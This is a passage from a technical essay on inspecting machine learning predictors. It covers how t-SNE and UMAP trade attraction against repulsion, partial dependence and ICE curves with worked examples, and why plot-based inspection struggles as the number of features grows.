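Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, found that t-SNE and UMAP differ mainly in how strongly the points attract one another relative to how strongly they repel. Many popular explanations instead credit UMAP's compact clusters to its topology and its cross-entropy. Böhm and colleagues ran t-SNE on the 70,000 digits of MNIST and kept the exaggeration factor above 1 for the whole run instead of only at the start. As the factor rose, the maps came to resemble those of other methods, including *Laplacian eigenmaps*, which places points using eigenvectors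 of a matrix built from the neighbour graph. In that method, neighbours attract one another, and only a constraint on the overall layout stops the points from collapsing into one.

| Exaggeration factor | Method with a similar map | Share of 15 nearest neighbours kept | Appearance of the digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard t-SNE | 34% | Ten clusters with little space between them |
| 4 | UMAP | 12% | Compact clusters, with 4, 7 and 9 close together, and likewise 3, 5 and 8 |
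| 30 | ForceAtlas2, a program for drawing networks | 6% | Clusters joined together |
| Very large | Laplacian eigenmaps | Not given | Similar digits on top of each other |

The strong attraction in UMAP is a side effect of negative sampling. With 70,000 points and 15 neighbours each, the full loss function has roughly 4,700 repulsive terms for every attractive term, but UMAP applies only five. When Böhm and colleagues included all the repulsive terms, the map spread out far too much, and they had to multiply the repulsion by 0.0001 to get something like an ordinary UMAP map. They say the usual maps are fine, but that UMAP does not minimise its stated loss function.

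When Böhm and colleagues replaced t-SNE's Gaussian affinities with equal weights for each point's 15 nearest neighbours, the map of the digits was almost identical. Most of what the map shows therefore seems to come from which points are neighbours.

The balance between attraction and repulsion does affect what a viewer sees. Böhm and colleagues also made a chain of 20 groups in 50 dimensions, each a fixed step from the last. Starting from a random layout without early exaggeration, standard t-SNE showed 20 clear clusters but lost their order. With an exaggeration factor of 30, it recovered the chain, but the groups were almost invisible. Böhm and colleagues recommend standard t-SNE for small clusters and close neighbours, and stronger attraction for gradual change, such as cells developing over time. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of structure to expect should probably draw both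 maps.

### Where the dots start

McInnes and colleagues suggested that UMAP preserves more of the overall arrangement than t-SNE, and a 2019 comparison on cell data by Becht and colleagues seemed to confirm it. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021), Kobak and Linderman showed that the comparison had confused the algorithm with its starting layout. The t-SNE runs had started from random positions, while the UMAP runs had started from Laplacian eigenmaps. They repeated the analysis with both kinds of start for both methods. The table gives the correlation between distances in the data and distances on the map for the three data sets:

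| Method and starting layout | Samusik data | Wong data | Han data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Neither t-SNE nor UMAP is consistently better, and both do much better with an informative initialization. With one, maps of random subsamples also agreed more closely with the map of all the data, and for t-SNE on the Wong data this agreement rose from 0.33 to 0.98.

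The reason is that gradient descent only pulls close neighbours together. If two halves of a group start on opposite sides of the plane, other groups may keep them apart, and the forces do not correct the overall layout. Kobak and Linderman showed this with 7,000 points on a slightly noisy circle. From a random start, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a torn tangle, whereas both produced a circle from an informative start. Starting from PCA also helps keep an analyst from choosing the random run that looks best.

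### Proofs that real clusters appear

Supporters can also point to mathematical guarantees. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that, during early exaggeration, each well-separated cluster in the data shrinks exponentially fast to a small ball on the map. They need three assumptions:

- **The data are clustered.** Any two points in the same cluster have an affinity of at least 1/(10*nm*), where *m* is the size of the cluster. For the result to say anything useful, affinities between clusters must also be very small.
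- **The settings suit the data.** The exaggeration factor, times the step size, times a point's total affinity with its own cluster, lies between 0.01 and 0.9. The standard settings meet this condition up to roughly 20,000 points.
- **The dots start close together**, in a square 0.02 wide.

The theorem doesn't rule out two clusters shrinking to the same place, although Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely from a random start. In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) tracked the centre of each cluster through the iterations and proved that the centres stay apart while the clusters shrink. With probability at least 0.99, every dot ends up at least twice as far from any dot in another cluster as from any dot in its own.

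Their conditions are stricter. Distances within a cluster must be nearly equal, as they are for round clouds in many dimensions, and distances between clusters must be somewhat larger. No cluster can be smaller than a tenth of the average size. The number of clusters must be much smaller than the fifth root of *n*, which is about 9 for 70,000 points, so even the ten digits of MNIST fall outside the theorem. The exaggeration factor must be far above *k*²√*n* log *n*, where *k* is now the number of clusters. For two clusters in 70,000 points, that is about 12,000, while the usual setting is 12. The proof therefore shows how t-SNE can find clusters, but it doesn't guarantee that a run with default settings will find them.

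Within those limits, t-SNE can separate round Gaussian clouds in *d* dimensions when their centres are only about *d* to the power 1/4 apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, even though each cloud has a radius of about √*d*. In 10,000 dimensions, that is a separation of around 10 between clouds with a radius of 100. A random linear projection onto a plane would need a separation on the order of the radius. Arora and colleagues also show that t-SNE separates a mixture of ten such clouds, with centres half a radius apart, that PCA merges into one mass.

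Both theorems assume that the data has clusters and prove that they appear on the map. They don't show that every cluster on a map exists in the data, and *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* proves that a map can look far more clustered than its data.

### The 2025 review

De Bodt and colleagues compared dimensionality reduction methods on four data sets: Wikipedia paragraphs, mouse brain cells, cells from developing brain tissue, and human genotypes. PCA preserved overall distances well, but t-SNE had the highest local quality on all four, measured by how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours were still among its nearest neighbours on the map.

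PCA produced a fuzzy cloud when applied to 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, while UMAP and t-SNE both showed recognisable topics such as mathematics and video games. UMAP separated the broad topics more clearly, but t-SNE also showed subtopics, such as individual countries.

t-SNE and UMAP did less well on the other data sets. In the mouse brain data, they separated about a dozen families of cells but did not show how these fit into three main classes, as PCA clearly did. In the developing tissue, they broke a continuous progression into clusters, while Laplacian eigenmaps put the cells in order of age. In the genetic data, a person with parents from different continents could appear inside one continent's cluster instead of between the two. So the case for t-SNE and UMAP is strongest for questions about close neighbours and distinct groups.

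The review also gives 20 recommendations, drawn from its contributors' experience. Several bear directly on reading these maps:

- Choose the method to suit the question, then try other methods and settings, such as different perplexities. Report which ones were tried.
- Ignore the distances between clusters on a t-SNE or UMAP map. Leave tick marks off the axes, since they invite readers to measure.
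- Investigate odd shapes. A long thin streak can mean that someone left the row number in the table as a feature.
- Don't run clustering or other analyses on the two map coordinates, because they will pick up the map's distortions. Use the original data or a version with more dimensions.
- If the map is important to the argument, report what fraction of neighbours it keeps.

These rules, together with the review's advice to check findings by other means, limit the map to a fairly modest role. They also address some of the criticism, since a false cluster does less harm if the analyst has to check it another way before reporting it.

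### Finding a predictor's mistakes

Suppose a classifier reads handwritten digits and gets 300 of 10,000 held-out images wrong. A table of errors would show how many 9s the classifier mistook for 4s, but not whether those 9s had anything in common. To find out, an analyst can make a t-SNE map of the images and colour each dot by the predicted digit. Most clusters will be nearly one colour. The places worth examining are patches of one colour inside a cluster of another, and borders where two colours mix. Circling each dot whose predicted digit differs from its recorded label makes the errors easier to spot. De Bodt and colleagues recommend drawing small, partly transparent dots in random order, so that large groups don't hide small ones.

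The next step is to look at the images themselves. Suppose 40 errors gather at one edge of the cluster of 9s, where the classifier predicted 4, and most turn out to be 9s with an open loop at the top. That suggests the classifier has trouble with open-topped 9s. Other patches of errors may come from faults in the data. De Bodt and colleagues mention wrong labels and duplicated samples among the problems that such maps have exposed. Duplicates can make a classifier look better than it is if copies of the same image appear in both the training and the test data.

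The analyst then has to test for the weakness without relying on the map. One way is to find each misread 9's nearest neighbours using all 784 pixels and compute the error rate among them. A better way is to collect new 9s with open loops and run the classifier on those. If it gets 40% of them wrong, compared with 3% of images overall, it does have trouble with open-looped 9s, whether or not the cluster's edge on the map was real.

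The same procedure works for houses, with the dots coloured by predicted price band, but a house's data can't be understood at a glance the way an image can. t-SNE and UMAP also provide no loadings, so the analyst has to compare the suspicious group's features with those of its neighbours in the table to see, for instance, whether its houses are unusually old or far from a station.

Like a PCA map, a t-SNE or UMAP map of the features is made without using the predictor, so it helps find only errors shared by cases with similar features. If a classifier confuses cases whose raw features differ, as it may, those errors will be scattered across the map. For a neural network, the analyst can instead map a layer's activations, as Zahavy and colleagues did for networks that play Atari games, but a separate test is needed to show that the network uses a pattern found there.

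## The case for curves: partial dependence and individual conditional expectation

Unlike a map, a curve plot shows what *f* would predict if a house were larger. Its vertical axis is in the units of the prediction, so a reader can also see how large the effect is.

### Friedman's average curve

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced partial dependence in an article mainly about gradient boosting. He pointed out that people can plot a function of one variable as a line and a function of two as a surface, but that functions of more variables are hard to picture. His solution was to choose one or two features and average over the rest. Write *S* for the chosen feature, *C* for all the others and *v* for a value of the chosen feature. The partial dependence function and its estimate from *n* data points are:

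$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{PD}(v) &= \mathbb{E}\left[f(v, X_C)\right] \\
\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}(v) &= \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, x_{iC})
\end{aligned}
$$

To find the height of the curve at 120 square metres, we set the size of every house in the table to 120, leave the other columns alone, run *f* on the altered rows and average the predictions. Then we do the same for other sizes and join the points.

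Friedman decided against the obvious alternative, averaging the predictions for houses that really measure about 120 square metres, because it mixes the effect of size with the effects of everything correlated with size. Suppose an additive predictor adds 1,000 to the price per square metre and 20,000 per room, and houses have one more room for every extra 25 square metres. The average prediction for real houses then rises by 1,800 per square metre, of which 800 comes from the rooms. Partial dependence gives the 1,000 that the predictor adds for size alone, but computing it requires running *f* on some odd houses, such as tiny ones with eight rooms.

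Friedman named two situations in which the average curve fully describes how *f* depends on a feature. In the first, *f* is additive in that feature, so the curves for individual cases differ only by a constant. In the second, *f* is the product of a function of that feature and a function of the rest, so the curves differ only by a factor. In the second situation, however, factors of opposite sign can cancel out in the average and hide the dependence.

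Friedman expected partial dependence plots to give useful clues but seldom a complete picture. In one example, a boosted predictor estimated the titanium in 13,317 garnets from ten other chemical concentrations and the geological setting. A partial dependence plot of gallium and zirconium together showed a strong interaction. The predictor hardly responded to either element when the other was at its lowest, and responded more as the other increased. Separate plots for each element would have hidden this by averaging over the other. Friedman also suggested drawing the curves for a few randomly chosen rows to check how far an average could be trusted.

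### The ICE procedure

Goldstein and colleagues turned this check into the main plot by drawing the curve for every row. For each row *i*, they run *f* with every value *v* on a chosen list while the row's other features stay as they are. In symbols, the ICE curve and its relation to partial dependence are:

$$
\mathrm{ICE}_i(v) = f(v, x_{iC}), \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{PD}}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{ICE}_i(v)
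$$

Computing a partial dependence plot this way already produces the ICE curves, so drawing them takes no further runs of *f*.

Goldstein and colleagues tried every value that occurs in the data, so a table of 1,000 rows needs a million predictions for one feature. A shorter list of values needs fewer predictions, and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* gives equally spaced values, random values and quantiles as common choices. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) explains that some software calls a single ICE curve a *ceteris paribus* curve, from the Latin for "other things equal".

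Goldstein and colleagues also put a dot on each curve at the row's actual value. The rest of the curve shows predictions for hypothetical cases, some of which may be unlike anything in the training data.

### A flat average of steep curves

Goldstein and colleagues made their case with a simulation. They drew three features independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and generated the outcome from this rule:

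$$
Y =
\begin{cases}
0.2X_1 + 5X_2 + \text{noise} & \text{if } X_3 \ge 0 \\
0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + \text{noise} & \text{if } X_3 < 0
\end{cases}
$$

The sign of *X*₃ decides whether *X*₂ raises or lowers the outcome. Suppose a predictor has learned the rule perfectly, without the noise. These are its predictions for four cases as *X*₂ changes:

| Case | X₁ | X₃ | X₂ = −1 | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 0.5 | X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
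| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.9 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.4 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −2.6 | −5.1 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.7 | −4.8 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| D | −1.0 | −0.2 | 4.8 | −0.2 | −2.7 | −5.2 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every curve is a straight line with a slope of 5 or −5, and their average is flat. The same holds for the whole population, because *X*₃ is at least 0 half the time:

$$
\mathrm{PD}(v) = 0.2\,\mathbb{E}[X_1] + v\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 5 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 5\right) = 0
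$$

A sample rarely splits exactly in half. If 520 rows out of 1,000 had *X*₃ at or above 0, the average curve would still be nearly flat, with a slope of 0.2. When Goldstein and colleagues fitted gradient boosted trees to 1,000 simulated rows, the partial dependence plot suggested that *X*₂ had no meaningful effect, while the ICE plot showed roughly straight lines, some rising and others falling.

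The term containing *X*₂ accounts for 99.8% of the variance of the perfect predictor, and 0.2*X*₁ accounts for the remaining 0.2%. An analyst who had only the average might still drop *X*₂ from further study. The factor multiplying *X*₂ is 5 for half the rows and −5 for the other half, so its effects cancel in the average, as the product case allows.

The average curve for *X*₃ is flat too. For a case with *X*₁ = 0 and *X*₂ = 0.6, the prediction jumps from −3 to 3 when *X*₃ crosses zero. If *X*₂ is −0.6 instead, the prediction drops from 3 to −3 at the same point. So the two features that affect the predictions most have flat partial dependence plots, and only *X*₁, which has little effect, has a plot with a visible slope.

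Goldstein and colleagues built the example to make the average fail. Most real interactions don't cancel completely, but partial cancellation is enough to mislead, and nobody can detect it from the average curve.

### Centred curves

Real ICE plots are messier than this one. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest to a standard data set of home values in census tracts around Boston and plotted the predictions against the age of the homes. The average curve was mostly flat, with perhaps a slight decline. The individual curves started at very different heights because some tracts are much more expensive than others, and this made differences in shape hard to see.

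A *centred* ICE plot removes the differences in height. It subtracts from each curve that curve's own value at a reference point *v*\*, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature:

$$
\mathrm{cICE}_i(v) = f(v, x_{iC}) - f(v^{*}, x_{iC})
$$

With the lowest value as the reference, every curve starts at zero, and its height at the right-hand edge is the total change in the prediction across the feature's range. In the toy house table with an interaction, the centred curve ends at 200,000 for a good location and 100,000 for a bad one. In the Boston data, the centred curves for age spread above and below zero, and interactions produced differences of up to about 14% of the full range of home values.

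The reference point affects how the plot looks. Curves that start together on the left can only separate towards the right, so a reader may think the interaction occurs at high values even if it occurs throughout. Centring also hides which cases had high predictions, so it helps to look at the uncentred plot as well.

### Why parallel curves mean no interaction

If *f* is additive in the chosen feature, it has the form in the first line below. Subtracting the curve for row *j* from the curve for row *i* gives the second:

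$$
\begin{aligned}
f(v, x_C) &= g(v) + h(x_C) \\
f(v, x_{iC}) - f(v, x_{jC}) &= h(x_{iC}) - h(x_{jC})
\end{aligned}
$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain *v*, so the gap between two curves is constant. The curves are therefore parallel, and they coincide after centring. Conversely, if all the centred curves coincide, then for those rows *f* is one shared curve plus a constant for each row. The other features may still interact with each other, since *h* can be arbitrarily complicated.

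When a predictor outputs probabilities, its curves can diverge even if its formula has no interaction term. A plain logistic regression is additive in the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of an event, so its curves are parallel on that scale but not when plotted as probabilities. If a feature adds 1 to the log-odds, a patient at 5% risk goes to 12.5% and a patient at 50% goes to 73%. Padmanabhan and colleagues teach clinicians that parallel lines indicate an additive effect and that diverging or crossing lines indicate interactions, but this rule can fail for probabilities. Goldstein and colleagues used log-odds for their own medical classifier, which predicted diabetes in 332 Pima Indians, and the curves for skin thickness still diverged, with many staying flat while others rose steeply.

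### Slopes and colours

Small differences in slope are hard to judge by eye, so Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slopes. A *derivative* ICE plot smooths each curve, estimates its slope at every value of the feature and draws those slopes as a line. If the feature has no interactions, the curves all have the same slope at each value, so their lines coincide. A panel underneath shows the standard deviation of the slopes at each value, which is zero where the curves are parallel and grows as their slopes diverge.

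In the simulated example, half the slopes for *X*₂ are 5 and half are −5, so the standard deviation is 5 across the whole range. The slopes for *X*₃ are near zero almost everywhere, but they vary sharply where *X*₃ is between about −0.025 and 0.025, because the fitted curves jump there. In the Boston data, the slopes for age are close to zero below about 60 and take both signs above it. An analyst can therefore see where in the range an interaction occurs. For predictors built from trees, the result depends partly on the smoothing, since the unsmoothed curves are step functions.

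*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) summarizes a similar panel with one number per feature. It computes the variance of the local effects at each feature value on a grid, averages these variances and takes the square root. The result measures how strongly the feature interacts with all the others combined.

An analyst can look for the source of an interaction by colouring each curve according to a second feature. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the Boston curves red if a tract's homes had more rooms than the median and blue otherwise. Predicted value tended to rise with age for tracts with more rooms and fall for those with fewer. The flat average curve had concealed these opposite trends, much as in the simulation.

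### A depression trial and white wine

One of Goldstein and colleagues' real examples uses data from the 156 patients in a clinical trial of depression treatments who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The outcome was each patient's score on the Hamilton scale after 15 weeks, with lower scores meaning less depression. An earlier analysis with a linear, additive model had found no significant difference between the treatments.

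Goldstein and colleagues fitted BART, a Bayesian method that adds up many small trees, to the treatment and 37 other features. They then changed each patient's treatment from therapy to drug and recorded the change in the prediction. The average line was flat, but the individual changes ranged from −3 to +3 points, almost 20% of the range of scores in the data, which they judged highly significant clinically. Colouring the lines by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better outcomes with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

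The example suits ICE well, because either treatment was a realistic option for a patient in the trial. Each curve shows what *f* would predict for a patient on the other treatment, which is close to what a doctor would ask. But 156 patients are few for a flexible predictor with 38 inputs. BART explained about 40% of the variation in the scores of the patients it was fitted to, which doesn't show how well it would predict the scores of new patients. The plot is good evidence that this predictor treats married and unmarried patients differently, but weaker evidence that the treatments themselves affect the two groups differently, although the trial data did better than the wine data below on a visual significance test.

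The wine data cover 5,000 Portuguese white wines, each with a quality score from blind tasters and 11 chemical measurements. The predictor was a small neural network. On average, its predicted score rose in a straight line with pH, so less acidic wines scored higher. Colouring the individual curves by alcohol content showed that this pattern held mainly for the stronger wines. For many of the weaker ones, the predicted score fell as pH rose from low values, then increased at higher pH. The data contained no weaker wines in the pH range where this increase occurred, and Goldstein and colleagues attributed it to extrapolation from the stronger wines.

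Raising pH from its lowest to its highest value changed the predictions by roughly 40% of the range of scores. The derivative plot showed the interaction mostly at low pH, since the slopes became more alike as pH increased. A winemaker who relied on the average curve would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the network's predictions for weak wines. The network explained only about 37% of the variation in the scores it was trained on, and Goldstein and colleagues warn that such results are sensitive to the network's settings.

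### Turning the curves into a ranking

Engineers often have a related problem when a detailed simulation, such as one of an aircraft wing or a turbine, is slow. They fit a fast predictor to a limited number of runs and study that instead to learn which design variables matter most. One common measure of a variable's importance is the standard deviation of its partial dependence curve, which is large when the curve varies a lot. This measure fails when opposite effects cancel out and leave the curve flat.

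Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, reverse the order of the two operations. They compute the standard deviation of each ICE curve and then average those numbers. They also report how much the numbers vary from curve to curve. For Goldstein and colleagues' simulated rule, they obtained:

| Feature | Spread of the average curve | Average spread of the ICE curves | Variation in spread between curves |
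|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.000 |
| X₂ | 0.003 | 2.908 | 0.000 |
| X₃ | 0.010 | 2.505 | 1.449 |

The usual measure ranks *X*₁ first and *X*₂ last, while the ICE measure puts *X*₂ first. The value of 2.9 agrees with a hand calculation, since a line with slope 5 over a feature distributed uniformly between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of 5/√3 = 2.89, whether it goes up or down. The ICE measure needs the same runs of *f* as a partial dependence plot.

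The average spread of the ICE curves is never smaller than the spread of their average curve, because averaging the curves first can only cancel movement. Palar and colleagues prove this for several classes of functions, and it follows in general from the triangle inequality. They correctly suggest reading a gap between the two numbers as a sign of interaction, but their suggestion that equal numbers signal no interaction is unreliable. In the toy house table, the spread is 100,000 in a good location and 50,000 in a bad one, for an average of 75,000. The average curve also has a spread of 75,000, so there is no gap even though size and location interact.

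The last column of the table detects the toy case, since the two spreads differ. As Palar and colleagues acknowledge, it misses *X*₂, whose curves all have the same spread but point in opposite directions. An analyst needs both checks. If the first two numbers are equal and the spread doesn't vary between curves, the centred curves must coincide and the feature has no interactions.

The method was also informative on an aerodynamic problem with nine inputs. Palar and colleagues fitted a polynomial predictor of drag to 6,000 simulations of wing sections, and it explained 99.4% of the variation in drag across another 600. One parameter for the shape of the lower surface had an almost flat average curve. Its ICE curves, coloured by the angle at which the wing meets the air, showed that increasing the parameter raised drag at positive angles and lowered it at smaller ones. A designer who dropped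 the parameter because of its flat average would have lost a way to control drag.

Since the predictor was so accurate, the curves probably describe the simulated physics fairly well, which is harder to claim for the depression and wine examples. But Palar and colleagues assume the inputs are independent. That is reasonable when engineers choose the designs themselves, but these wing sections came from a database of existing shapes, whose parameters may be related.

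### Curves in medicine and psychology

Clinical researchers use the plots with weaker predictors and much larger data sets. In *Uncovering nonlinear patterns in time-sensitive prehospital breathing emergencies*, Hill, Jonsson and colleagues (2025) studied 132,395 ambulance missions in Stockholm for patients with breathing problems. They predicted the probability that the crew would judge the patient to be at high risk and plotted it against the ambulance's response time. Predicted risk was generally highest for short response times, as one would expect if dispatchers send ambulances fastest to the sickest patients. For patients over 60, it began to rise again after about two hours. For younger men, it kept rising at very long response times.

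An average over all patients would have blurred these patterns. Hill and colleagues suggest that call centres check again on patients who have waited a long time. However, their predictor ranked a high-risk patient above one who wasn't high-risk only 66% of the time. The curves also can't show that waiting made anyone worse, because patients who waited two hours differed from those who waited ten minutes in ways the predictor had no data on. Hill and colleagues present the work as exploratory, which seems right.

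A single curve can help in discussing one patient. Padmanabhan and colleagues highlighted one person's curve in a plot of predicted heart disease. As they changed the slope of a segment of the heart trace, that patient's predicted risk moved in the same direction as the average but stayed below it. For another measurement from the trace, some patients' curves were U-shaped while others moved in only one direction. They caution that such differences may reflect noise or overfitting rather than real differences between patients.

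In *What does a good day look like?*, Folk, Henninger and Dunn (2026) used curves on data with over 100 features, far more than in the other examples. The data came from two waves of the American Time Use Survey, with 9,286 and 6,196 people. A random forest used the minutes spent on each activity to predict whether someone would rate the day as better than typical. For each activity they plotted, they recalculated every person's prediction at 65 values between 0 and 16 hours, which took about 600,000 predictions per activity for the larger wave.

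The centred curves for work were flat up to six hours and then fell steeply. Socialising brought little further benefit after two hours, but time with friends continued to help for up to five or six. A linear model, with a single slope for each activity, could not have shown these thresholds. But the forest's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on good and typical days, was only 62–63%, against 50% for guessing. Because the other activities stayed fixed while work rose to 16 hours, many of the hypothetical days must also have lasted more than 24 hours. Folk and colleagues shaded the range containing 95% of people's actual times, which helps readers discount the rest.

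They found these patterns by first ranking the activities by how much each contributed to the forest's accuracy and then concentrating on the top 20. They drew only a random subset of the ICE curves because thousands of lines would have covered the plot, which *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls the "spaghetti plot" problem. The curves were still useful with 100 features, but people used a ranking to choose which ones to look at.

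### Which feature is responsible?

Diverging curves show that a feature interacts with others but not which ones, as supporters of ICE plots acknowledge. In the plot of *X*₂, some lines rise and others fall, but nothing identifies *X*₃ as the interacting feature. Palar and colleagues note the same limit in their own measures and recommend combining them with statistics for pairs of features. According to *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, the curves also don't show how the predictor builds the interaction.

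Colouring helps if the analyst guesses the right feature. Colouring by *X*₁ leaves the rising and falling lines thoroughly mixed, while colouring by *X*₃ separates them completely. With three features, two attempts are enough. With 1,000 features, each plot has 999 possible colourings, and checking all of them for every feature would take 999,000 plots, so some researchers leave the search to an algorithm.

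Colouring by the wrong feature may also separate the curves. If the table contains a fourth feature that *f* does not use but that usually has the same sign as *X*₃, colouring by it would separate the curves almost as well. The analyst can tell the two features apart by changing the suspected one and redrawing the curve. Changing *X*₃ from 0.4 to −0.4 for case A changes the slope for *X*₂ from 5 to −5, whereas changing the fourth feature has no effect.

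Interactions among three features are harder to find this way. Suppose the slope for *X*₂ were 5 when *X*₃ and *X*₄ had the same sign and −5 when they had opposite signs. Colouring by either one alone would leave rising and falling lines mixed within each colour. The analyst would have to colour by both at once, and with 1,000 features there are 498,501 such pairs for each plot.

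## The case that looking fails as features multiply

Sceptics accept that plots can help when a predictor has three features, or perhaps a few dozen. But they argue that as the number of features *p* grows, there are soon more plots than anyone can look at, and the ones people do draw can miss important interactions. The data also become so sparse that it is unclear which cases are alike.

### Too many plots

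An analyst can plot the joint partial dependence of two features as a heat map. With *p* features there are *p*(*p* − 1)/2 pairs and *p*(*p* − 1)(*p* − 2)/6 triples. The table shows how long it would take to look at each pair and triple for ten seconds, without a break.

| Features | Pairs | Time for pairs | Triples | Time for triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 7.5 minutes | 120 | 20 minutes |
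| 57 | 1,596 | 4.4 hours | 29,260 | 3.4 days |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 58 days | 166,167,000 | 53 years |
| 1,821 | 1,657,110 | 192 days | 1,004,761,030 | 318 years |

The last row corresponds to a real data set, the PhoneStudy, described in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). The study used 1,821 features of people's smartphone behaviour to study their personalities. The features depended on one another, and their individual effects were small or nonlinear. Even one plot per feature is too many at this scale. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, point out that users struggle to understand a predictor from hundreds of effect plots.

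ICE plots shorten the search, because a single plot shows whether a feature interacts with any other feature. A person could look at 1,000 of them in under three hours. But colouring the curves to find which feature it interacts with requires most of the work that the plots had saved.

Crowded ICE plots add to the problem. The usual remedy is to draw only some of the curves, as Goldstein and colleagues did even in a simple simulation, but a random sample can miss the cases that matter. If 1% of cases have an unusual curve, a sample of 50 curves will include none of them about 60% of the time.

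Anyone who scans many plots will also find chance patterns. In one example from *General Pitfalls*, the outcome was the sum of nine features plus noise, and a tenth feature had no effect. The tenth feature's partial dependence curve varied between random forests fitted to different samples of 100 rows, and a single plot could not show this variation. Suppose 1% of feature pairs with no real interaction look interesting by chance. An analyst who checked every pair would find about 16 false interactions among 57 features and about 5,000 among 1,000 features.

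These chance patterns exist in *f*, so they mislead only a reader who wants to learn about the process that generated the data. The analyst can check a pattern by refitting the predictor to new data, but must then draw more plots.

### An interaction that pair plots miss

Looking at every pair may still not be enough. Suppose a predictor multiplies three features, each of which is −1 or +1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Its partial dependence on one feature, and on two, is:

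$$
\begin{aligned}
f(x) &= x_1 x_2 x_3 \\
\mathrm{PD}(x_1) &= x_1\,\mathbb{E}[x_2]\,\mathbb{E}[x_3] = 0 \\
\mathrm{PD}(x_1, x_2) &= x_1 x_2\,\mathbb{E}[x_3] = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The same is true of the other features and pairs, so all three curves and all three heat maps would be flat, although each feature can reverse every prediction. Any measure of interaction computed from these averages would also be zero.

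The ICE curves for *x*₁ do better. There are four possible curves, depending on the values of the other two features:

| x₂ | x₃ | Prediction at x₁ = −1 | Prediction at x₁ = +1 | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | Rises |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Falls |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | Falls |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | Rises |

These curves form a large X on the plot, so the analyst can see that *x*₁ interacts with at least one other feature. Colouring them by *x*₂ or *x*₃ alone leaves one rising and one falling curve in each colour. The rising and falling curves separate only when the analyst colours them by whether *x*₂ and *x*₃ have the same sign. If the predictor multiplied five features, all averages over one to four features would be flat, and the analyst would have to colour the curves by four features at once.

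Finding interactions in ICE plots is harder when the predictor uses more of its features. If *f* has 1,000 features but ignores 997 of them, the ICE curves for those 997 are exactly flat. The analyst can find the other three by looking at 1,000 plots, and then needs to try only a few ways of colouring their curves by another feature's value. The search becomes impractical when hundreds of features have crossing curves. Herbinger and colleagues note that even colour-coded ICE curves become harder to read when interactions are complex.

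The averages are exactly flat only because the features are perfectly balanced. If *x*₃ were +1 in 60% of cases, its mean would be 0.2, and the heat map for *x*₁ and *x*₂ would show a faint version of the interaction. Rules like this are also hard for some algorithms to learn, such as a decision tree that chooses one split at a time, because no first split reduces the error. So perfect cancellation is probably rare in fitted predictors.

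Partial cancellation is easier to learn and can still hide a strong effect. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* gives an example in which the outcome is *x*₁²*x*₂(1 + *x*₃) plus noise, and *x*₃ has a mean of −1. The average of 1 + *x*₃ is zero, so the partial dependence curve for *x*₁ is flat. The curve was almost flat for every type of predictor fitted to 100,000 simulated rows, including boosted trees.

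However, pair plots would reveal this interaction. The heat map for *x*₁ and *x*₃ is not flat, because *x*₂ also has a mean of −1 and doesn't cancel out. Colouring the ICE curves for *x*₁ by whether *x*₃ is above −1 would sort about three quarters of them correctly.

### Empty space and similar distances

The sceptics' geometric argument applies to maps as well as curves. Dividing the range of each feature into ten intervals gives 10^*p* cells for *p* features. A million houses would average 10,000 per cell with two features and one per cell with six. With 20 features, they could occupy at most one cell in a hundred trillion.

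Real data can be nearly as sparse. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer et al. (1999) divided each dimension of two real data sets into just two intervals, and most rows still fell into different cells. An ICE curve that varies one feature of a house mostly passes through cells that contain no houses.

Distances also become more alike. Take two random points whose features are independent and standard normal, meaning they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared difference in each feature has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8, and the squared distance *D*² is the sum of *p* such terms:

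$$
\mathbb{E}[D^2] = 2p, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(D^2) = \sqrt{8p}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{SD}(D^2)}{\mathbb{E}[D^2]} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{p}}
$$

For normally distributed features, the relative spread of the squared distances between random points falls from 100% with two features to 45% with ten, 14% with a hundred and 4.5% with a thousand. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions, of which none was below 20 and most were near 25. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same decline for uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data once standardised.

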